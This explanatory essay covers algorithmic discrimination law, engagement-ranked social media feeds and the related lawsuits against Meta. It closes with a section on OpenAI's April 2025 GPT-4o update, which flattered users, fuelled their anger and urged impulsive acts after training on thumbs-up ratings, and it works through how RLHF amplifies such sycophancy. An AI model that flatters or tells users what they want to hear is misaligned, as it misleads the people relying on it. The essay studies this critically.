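They also work out which combinations of accuracy and disparity are mathematically possible, given the size of each group and how many of its members would repay. In the example above, a perfect model would approve 300 people in group A and 225 in group B. Closing that 75-person gap takes at least 75 errors, because each error changes one group's total by one. A model that makes 185 errors could therefore approve both groups at the same rate, but the lender's data may not contain enough information to build such a model.

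Laufer and colleagues prove that searching for a model with a smaller gap and no loss of performance is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so it is a weak reason for a company not to search, and Laufer and colleagues argue that the difficulty is unlikely to prevent useful searches in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some had smaller gaps on new data, occasionally with no loss of performance. A company can be expected to find a less discriminatory model if a modest search would reveal one, even though it can't promise to find the least discriminatory model possible.

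All of this takes the data and the target variable as given. Laufer and colleagues note that a claimant could challenge those choices too, and they may matter more. The largest improvement in the health-risk score came from predicting illness as well as cost, and a search limited to models that predicted cost alone would not have produced it.

### When a developer can stop looking

Critics of the duty object that a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) treats the search as an optimal stopping problem. A developer repeatedly trains a model using a procedure with some randomness, such as a random choice of training records. Each model meets the lender's standard for accuracy, and the developer keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups. The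 developer should stop when the expected benefit of training one more model is no greater than the cost.

If a model costs *c* to train and the developer values a one-unit reduction in the gap at *b*, the search can stop when the expected reduction is at most *c*/*b*. The expected reduction is the probability that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The developer doesn't know either number, but it can put a ceiling on both. The improvement can't exceed the current gap, *u*. After *t* models, the ceiling on the probability is

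*p*_t = 1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1))

for *t* greater than 1, where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The search stops once *u* × *p*_t falls below *c*/*b*. With a gap of 10 percentage points and a δ of 5%, the ceiling on the expected reduction is 1.1 points after 60 models and 0.1 points after 1,000. The ceiling holds whenever the developer chooses to stop, so it can examine its results as it goes.

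In practice, the benefit usually runs out sooner. Hays and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with three common types of model. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Following their rule typically meant training tens of models more than necessary, and it did worse on the mortgage data. The search was also worthwhile, because the largest and smallest gaps among models trained in the same way often differed by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five.

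The researchers trained about 4 million models for an estimated $165 in computing, or about four cents per thousand. But they used only 3,000 records at a time, while a real lender may have millions. They warn that larger datasets would probably produce less variation and cost more per model. None of the three datasets recorded whether anyone repaid a loan. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, whether they had a job and whether a mortgage application ended in a loan. The mortgage outcome partly reflects lenders' own past decisions, which makes it a poor target for the same reason that recruiters' past choices are.

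The guarantee covers only one training procedure. A lender could satisfy it by choosing a procedure that produces nearly identical models, and it would not show whether better data or a different target would narrow the gap. Hays and colleagues present it as one part of a larger search, after which a developer can turn to other choices. It still addresses the complaint that a duty to search has no end. Regulators can also use the point at which a company stopped to estimate how much it was willing to spend on a smaller gap.

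### What a claimant would need to prove an alternative

As long as claimants carry the burden, they need a cheaper way to meet it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical applicant who challenges a large model that screens written applications and video interviews. The applicant can't afford to train a rival model. The employer refuses to share the training data or the model, claiming they are trade secrets. The judge agrees, and the applicant loses even though a better model may exist.

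The researchers' solution is to prove that a better model exists without building it. One can plot every possible model by its prediction error and the gap it creates between groups. The best achievable combinations form a curve called the Pareto frontier, where no model can reduce the gap without increasing its prediction error. If the employer's model is far from the frontier, other models would do better on one measure and no worse on the other.

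Finding the frontier for large models would normally require training many of them. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for how the frontier shifts as models and datasets grow. A claimant could train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them and estimate the frontier for a model as large as the employer's. The claimant would need test data, and the employer would have to hand over a small sample of its training data, the approximate size of its model and the amount of data used to train it, but not the model itself.

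So far the evidence for the method is limited to theory and small experiments on synthetic data. The method also faces a legal problem under Title VII, because an employer could reply that it never refused to adopt a model nobody had built. It would probably be more useful earlier in a case, to persuade a judge to order the employer to disclose more or to explain why it hadn't searched for a less discriminatory model.

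### Judging the inputs instead of the outcomes

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues propose a different approach, the input accountability test, in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (2021). The test checks whether each fact a model uses is a fair stand-in for something the business may legitimately consider. It does not require similar approval rates across groups.

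They take the idea from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the Supreme Court rejected Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The state defended the rule as a measure of strength, but it could have tested strength directly. Height can be written as

height = *a* + *b* × strength + *e*

where *e* is the part of a person's height that strength doesn't explain. If *e* is related to sex, then women who are as strong as the men will still tend to be shorter, and the height rule will penalise them for it. Height therefore fails the test. In lending, the legitimate target is creditworthiness. Suppose that, among equally creditworthy borrowers, Black borrowers went to colleges where more students default on their loans. A college's default rate would then fail the test, even if it helped predict repayment overall.

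The test appeals to lenders because they can check inputs before training a model, and they don't have to eliminate differences that reflect real differences in creditworthiness. It also catches a fault that would be excused if an input only had to correlate with the outcome. But the test needs an unbiased measure of creditworthiness, and lenders observe repayment only for the people they approved. In a large dataset, almost every input will still have some relationship with race after accounting for creditworthiness, so someone must decide how much to allow. Testing inputs separately can also miss pairs that pass individually but together identify a group quite well.

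Bartlett and colleagues' test would permit a lender to use Model 1 if all its inputs passed, but a duty to search would not, because Model 2 makes the same number of errors with a much smaller gap. The disagreement is over whether a company that uses fair inputs must also avoid a disparity that serves no purpose. Requiring this is closer to *Griggs*, in which the Court objected to barriers that the job did not require. But the input test is a useful addition, because a search among models that share a bad input may leave that input unexamined.

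### Upstart and the price of accuracy

The best-known attempt to carry out a search involved Upstart, whose models help lenders approve and price personal loans. The models used unusual facts about applicants, including their higher education. After civil rights groups objected that this might disadvantage Black borrowers, Upstart agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor found a disparate impact on Black applicants compared with non-Hispanic white ones. It then identified several alternative models that reduced the disparity and performed comparably to the original.

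Upstart and the monitor disagreed about what "comparably" meant, and the monitorship ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy, if any, a lender must give up for a smaller disparity. Black and colleagues would treat two models as equivalent if the company using them would regard them as interchangeable in practice. This is sensible when accuracy differs in the fourth decimal place, but it doesn't help when the company says every fraction of a point matters.

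Government guidance on the cost of alternatives has been inconsistent. Hays and colleagues report that the Department of Housing and Urban Development said in 2020 that companies need not accept alternatives with "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail "simply because there will be some amount of increased cost". In neither statement did the department specify how much added cost is acceptable.

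One test is whether the measured difference is larger than the uncertainty in the measurement. If it isn't, the lender has no good evidence that the alternative is worse. The lender can fairly answer that even a small expected loss adds up over many loans. But a company that regularly changes its models already accepts small, uncertain differences for other reasons, such as speed or ease of maintenance. It would need to explain why it treats the same difference as decisive only when the benefit goes to Black borrowers.

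The monitorship was voluntary, so Upstart could refuse and no court had to decide who was right. The monitorship shows how far a search can get when a company opens its model to outsiders, but also that the search alone doesn't determine which model the company must use.

### SafeRent and Earnest

SafeRent sells landlords a score that rates prospective tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher and a long record of paying her rent, sued the company in Massachusetts in 2022 after a landlord that used its score turned her down. She and the other plaintiffs alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers, even though a voucher guarantees that a public agency will pay much of the rent. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have low credit scores and to use vouchers, so ignoring vouchers would affect them more.

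This alternative is simpler than the ones in the mathematical papers. Adding the voucher would give a landlord better information about whether it will receive the rent, and would probably also narrow the gap. The lender in the earlier example had to weigh five extra bad loans against a fairer result, but SafeRent had little reason to expect such a trade-off.

SafeRent argued that landlords, not the company, decide who gets a flat. But the Fair Housing Act provision that forbids making a home unavailable because of race does not limit who can be sued, whereas the applicants suing Workday had to show that it was an employer's agent. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley allowed the race claim against SafeRent to proceed on the allegation that its score helped deny people housing. Landlords chose to use the score, but the plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent alone decided what went into it, and only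 SafeRent could have added vouchers.

SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, and a judge approved the agreement in November 2024. The company agreed to stop giving landlords scores for voucher holders for five years unless an independent organisation had validated the score. It did not admit wrongdoing, and the court never ruled on business necessity. The settlement protects applicants from an untested score, but landlords can still look at the same credit records and make the same mistake.

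In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Attorney General Andrea Campbell alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal effects. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to stop using the rate, test its models and keep written records of how it manages them.

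The college default rate shows how the approaches in this section can work together. An outcome test would reveal the gap, the input test would identify the rate as a likely cause, and a search would show how well the model predicts without it. Earnest trained and used its own models, so no vendor could share the blame. The settlement came less than three months after President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate impact, and it relied partly on state consumer protection law, which the order could not change.

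### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and the CFPB applies it through Regulation B. From 1977 the regulation said that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to credit. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB replaced that language with a statement that the Act does not provide for an effects test. The change took effect on July 21.

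Under the new wording, which NCLC quotes, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people. The rule would therefore let a lender use college default rates to improve its predictions, even if it could easily drop them, but not to exclude Black borrowers. Three years earlier, the CFPB was urging lenders to search for less discriminatory models, as Hays and colleagues note.

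The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) quotes the bureau's view that the Act lacks "effects-based language". Title VII, by contrast, also bans practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Supreme Court relied on similar words when it found that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The bureau concluded that aligning the regulation with the statute mattered more than anyone's reliance on the old rule. It also worried that liability for effects would push lenders to consider race, in conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

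Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). NCLC, a consumer law group that represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits against the rule, argues that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the credit law. In the 1970s, committees in both houses wrote in their reports that the effects test should apply, and Congress later amended the Act several times without removing it. This history is the best argument against the rule, but the current Supreme Court usually gives committee reports less weight than statutory text, which is the basis of the best argument for the rule.

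The bureau's view does not bind judges, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires courts to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency. A borrower can therefore still argue that the Act covers unequal effects, but can no longer cite the regulation in support. Judges don't have to defer to the old version of the regulation either.

Two lawsuits ask courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical analysis or software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). Lenders have less reason to pay for such work if no one can hold them liable for unequal effects. The plaintiffs also object that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments,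 that it analysed the costs poorly and that its acting director lacked authority to issue the rule. A court could strike down the rule on those grounds without deciding what the Act means.

The plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule during the case, so it remains in force. The two sides will file written arguments until January 12, 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the loser to appeal, perhaps as far as the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29.

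Until a court rules, borrowers' rights depend on the kind of loan. The Fair Housing Act still covers unequal effects in mortgages and other home loans, although the housing department proposed in January to repeal its disparate impact regulation. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans like those Upstart helps make, borrowers may have to rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections, and Maryland added a housing rule in May.

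Lenders are challenging these state rules too. By September the Mortgage Bankers Association had sued to block New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender could reduce that risk by training its models without data on race and using race only to compare the results, as Black and colleagues suggest. It would still be choosing a model partly for its racial effect, and the outcome of the association's lawsuit may help determine whether that is lawful.

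## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

A lender's model harms some applicants by treating one group worse than another, but a social media feed can harm users regardless of group, by showing them angrier posts than they would choose or keeping them on the app longer than is good for them. Discrimination law offers little help against this kind of harm. In 2026, American claimants instead used negligence, consumer protection and public nuisance law, and won two large cases against Meta.

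### How a feed orders posts

A platform has far more posts available than any user could read, so its software scores each one and shows the highest scores first. Facebook's ad auction uses the predicted probability of a single response, but a feed usually combines several predictions:

score = Σ *w*_k × *p*_k

Here *p*_k is the predicted probability that this user will take action *k*, such as liking a post or replying to it, and *w*_k is the weight the platform gives that action. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

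In the code Twitter published that spring, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. Counting only these two actions, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235. Suppose the same user has a 3% chance of liking an insulting political post and a 4% chance of replying to it. That post scores 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.555, so it appears above the photo.

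Both predictions may be accurate, since people do reply to insults, often to object. The skew comes from treating a reply as a sign that the user wanted to see the post, much as the health-risk score was based on spending as a sign of need. The weights can also correct the skew. Twitter gave a weight of −369 to the chance that a user would report a post. With a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would report the political post, its score falls to 0.186 and the photo appears first. People at the company chose the weights and could change them without retraining any model.

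### What Twitter's ranking favoured

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Because the chronological set reflected whom participants chose to follow, any difference between the sets came from the ranking.

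The algorithm chose tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), partisanship (0.24) and hostility towards the other political side (0.24) than those in the chronological feed. If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet it chose would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Reading the algorithm's tweets also made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

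For each tweet, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection (by 0.06 standard deviations), which Twitter could fairly cite in its defence. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations), so people's reactions to political tweets seem to have been a poor guide to what they wanted to see.

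Milli and colleagues then built a third feed by ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and keeping the top ten. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, mostly because it removed tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore replace one skew with another. The researchers avoided this in a further version by ranking the less hostile tweet higher when a person had rated two equally.

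This part of the study was exploratory. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the tweets in the pool, so a platform choosing from millions of tweets might do better. It would first have to find out what its users want, and platforms rarely ask them, although they observe clicks constantly.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The evidence that skewed feeds change the people who read them is weaker. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. The study followed 9,386 adults for up to six months, using a browser extension that either left a person's feed unchanged or applied one of the alternatives. Two moved up posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Two others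 replaced political posts, either with ones that challenged party stereotypes or with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. On the researchers' broader index of polarisation, the effect was only 0.03 standard deviations. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use rose by 19 seconds on X and fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit.

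The extension did not work in phone apps, which probably weakened the effects. But a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved polarising posts down the feed, also found only a small change of 2.1 degrees. According to Stray and colleagues, large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no measurable effect on polarisation from chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts, less content from like-minded sources or removing political ads. Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds and found mixed effects on political opinions but none on hostility between the parties.

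Ranking may have little influence on attitudes that people have held for years. These experiments may also have missed the main effect, because they changed what some users saw but not what everyone else posted. If engagement ranking rewards people for writing angry posts, a chronological feed will be full of angry posts too. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised ranking and rewards for engagement together increased polarisation, but nobody has tested this by changing a whole platform. There is good evidence that engagement ranking skewed Twitter's feed, but much less evidence that correcting such a skew would make users better off.

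### From unequal effects to defective design

Disparate impact law would not help these users even if the evidence of harm were stronger. If a ranking makes everyone's feed angrier by the same amount, the adverse impact ratio is exactly 1, however harmful the feed is. The ratio compares groups of people with each other, not with how they would have fared under a better design. The law also does not protect kinds of content.

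Teenagers come closer to being a disadvantaged group. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes an internal Meta presentation from June 2023: "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." But the federal statute on age discrimination at work doesn't cover teenagers using Instagram, because it applies to employment and protects people aged 40 or over.

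The nearest legal test is for defective design. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, a product is defective if its maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a "reasonable alternative design" and the product was not reasonably safe without it. This test resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative, but the differences matter for a feed.

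| | Less discriminatory alternative (Title VII) | Reasonable alternative design (Restatement) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unequal effect on a protected group | Foreseeable injury to anyone |
| Who proves the alternative | The claimant, once the employer has proved necessity | The claimant, as part of the initial case |
| Cost of the alternative | It must still serve the employer's need | It can cost more if the added safety is worth it |
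| Must the defendant have refused it? | Yes | No |
| What the claimant can win | A change of practice and back pay | Damages for the injury, sometimes with punitive damages |

The most important difference is in how the two tests treat cost. If a platform could define its need as engagement, any alternative that reduced engagement would fail the Title VII test. In a design case, lost engagement is one cost to weigh against the injuries avoided. Suppose a safer ranking would cost Instagram $20 a year in advertising for each teenage user. Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, so the change would cost $3.9 million a year there. If it spared one user in 1,000 an illness that does $30,000 of harm, it would avoid $5.9 million of harm, and the current design would be hard to defend. If it spared only one in 2,000, it would avoid $2.9 million of harm, less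 than it cost. The field experiments can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because their participants were adults.

Some states make the claimant's task easier. In California, once a claimant proves that a product's design caused an injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978). But in 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the Los Angeles cases against social media companies, dismissed the product liability claims because she did not consider the platforms products in the usual sense. She let the negligence claims proceed, which required the claimants to prove that the companies had failed to take reasonable care. The claimants could still use evidence of safer designs to prove this.

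### The Los Angeles verdict and the settlements

The first of these cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube in ways that encouraged addictive use and contributed substantially to her mental health problems. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of it and Google for 30%, which left no share of the responsibility to K.G.M. or her family.

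The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. Malice in California law includes conscious disregard for others' safety, so jurors did not have to find that either company wanted to hurt anyone. A company can therefore face punitive damages for a design meant only to increase engagement, if it knew the design was dangerous and kept using it.

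The verdict is less informative about ranking because the case also concerned features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and the jury did not have to decide how much of the harm came from the order of the posts. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so the result isn't final.

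Only one Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026)). Jury selection began on October 28 for a trial of two more teenagers' claims. Meta settled with the second of them on October 30, and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with both by November 2 (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). Thousands of similar cases are pending. Settlements compensate the people who sued, but they leave other claimants without a ruling on which designs are unreasonable.

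Meta reached a much larger settlement with nearly every state on August 26, eight days after a federal trial began. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, while the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026) describes $17.1 billion as guaranteed, with up to $5.7 billion more if other companies reach similar agreements. The settlement, which needed court approval, sets a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and blocks overnight use, and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also stop showing these users like counts and offer them a feed that is not personalised. Because that feed is optional, the one most teenagers see can still be ranked for engagement.

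### New Mexico's public nuisance case

New Mexico's own case against Meta examined how the feed works in more detail. In March a jury found that Meta had misled young users about the platforms' risks, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance. On August 6 he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to help repair the harm.

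*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. The comparison suits a neutral-looking objective because a factory's owner may have to pay for pollution even though the owner only wanted to make goods.

He found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers, and that other objectives were available. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could have given more weight to safety, asked users what they valued or measured value over longer periods. This is good evidence that Meta had a choice, but it doesn't show how much any of those rankings would have protected teenagers, and a claimant in a design case would probably need evidence of that.

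Biedscheid also limited what he would ask of Meta. He accepted that the platforms help people stay in touch and find support, and said that the remedy should not make them uncompetitive. He found that Meta shared responsibility for the nuisance with Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X, and had to repair only the part it had contributed. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* reports that Meta said it would appeal.

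### Immunity, free speech, causation and choice

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. If a teenager sued over a video that promoted starvation, Meta could answer that someone else had made it. The claimants therefore sued over the companies' designs. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher. Judge Williams used similar reasoning in the Washington case over college ads.

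The argument is strongest for features such as autoplay, which work the same way whatever a post contains. It is weaker for ranking, because choosing and ordering other people's work is much of what a publisher does. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 immunity covers algorithmic recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that it does. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge". The Third Circuit held that such recommendations are TikTok's own speech and fall outside the immunity.

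The Third Circuit's reasoning creates another problem for claimants, because the First Amendment protects a company's own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but it expressly did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected too. A company that describes its ranking as neutral between messages may therefore have a weaker claim that the ranking expresses a message of its own.

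Judge Biedscheid ordered limits on teenagers' time, notifications and contact with adults, but did not order Meta to change its recommendation algorithm because doing so would probably raise problems under Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to AskFuzz's *Meta faces $567M penalty over teen mental health harms*. If other judges follow him, a platform could be held liable for the effects of its ranking objective without having to change it.

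Meta also disputes causation. After the Los Angeles verdict, it said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). In New Mexico, an expert for the state estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. The expert based this on earlier studies and a 2023 state survey, adjusted for other factors the survey recorded. But unhappy teenagers may also use social media more, and one survey can't easily separate the two effects. Scientific American notes evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report higher well-being than those who don't use it at all.

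Even if the estimate is right, it covers all social media, and no one has worked out how much of the harm comes from ranking. K.G.M. could win without that figure because a negligence claimant needs to show only that the company's conduct was a substantial cause of the injury. The missing figure is a larger obstacle for anyone asking a court to order a particular change to the feed.

User choice is a better defence for adults than for teenagers. An adult on Twitter chose whom to follow and could switch to the chronological feed, although the audit found that the ranking made the feed more hostile than those choices alone would have. Meta's own research gave it reason to doubt that defence for teenagers. An internal presentation from May 2020 described the part of the brain responsible for judgment and foresight as still immature in teenagers, and called them "very vulnerable" to novelty and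 reward.

### The EU's revised product liability directive

Europe is resolving by legislation one question that Kuhl had to decide herself. Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, makes software a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. The software's developer counts as its manufacturer. The directive excludes information itself, so a claimant could not sue under it over the content of a post. A claim about the ranking software looks possible, but courts will have to decide whether a social media feed is a product or a service.

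The claimant must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but does not have to propose an alternative design. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the needs of its intended users. The injury can be medically recognised psychological harm, which would cover many of the conditions at issue in the American trials.

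The most useful changes for claimants concern evidence. Someone with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, a claimant can have the court presume a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely, and the company then has to rebut it. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that the defect came from a later update under its control, which matters for a feed whose weights may change from week to week.

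These rules would have helped the hypothetical job applicant whose employer kept its model secret, but they do not cover the harm the applicant suffered. According to the directive's preamble, discrimination does not by itself create liability, so victims of a skewed hiring or credit score still have to rely on indirect discrimination law.

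## A chatbot trained on users' approval: GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update, because the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants even against the facts or good judgment. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it. But the company had begun to train GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them.

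A chatbot trained on users' approval can write whatever earns that approval, whereas a social media feed ranks posts that other people have written. OpenAI publicly explained the mistake twice within a week. In both accounts it was frank about who decided what, but it gave no test scores or reward weights, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

### How OpenAI tested, released and withdrew the update

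Once a language model has learned to predict the next word, post-training shapes how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's method. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

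The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on what a user has told it before. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the cause.

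Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new version, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had liked it.

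By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

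OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also said it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good.

### The arithmetic of training on preferences

The standard way to turn approval into a training objective begins with paired comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that accounts for the raters' choices. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

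P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

so the gap between the two scores is ln(P / (1 − P)). If raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 55% of the time, the flattering answer scores higher by Δ = ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

In the last step, engineers adjust the chatbot to earn high scores while keeping it close to the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual objective, which for each prompt maximises

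average reward − τ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the starting model's, and τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting. Suppose that only two answers are possible. The starting model gives the flattering one with probability *q*₀ and the new model gives it with probability *q*. Apart from a constant, the objective is

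*q*Δ − τ [*q* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))]

Setting its derivative to zero gives

*q* / (1 − *q*) = e^(Δ/τ) × *q*₀ / (1 − *q*₀)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(Δ/τ). With τ = 0.1, that is e^2.0, or about 7.4. Although the raters were almost indifferent, a model that started out flattering people half the time, at odds of 1, will do so 7.4 / 8.4 = 88% of the time, and one that started at 5% will reach 28%.

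The example assumes that the answers are otherwise equally good, the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, nothing else contributes to the reward, and training reaches the exact maximum. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. The result also depends heavily on τ. The 50% rate rises to 73% with a τ of 0.2, but only to 55% with a τ of 1. OpenAI's new signal came from clicks on single answers rather than paired comparisons, but the last step works the same way for any score that favours flattery.

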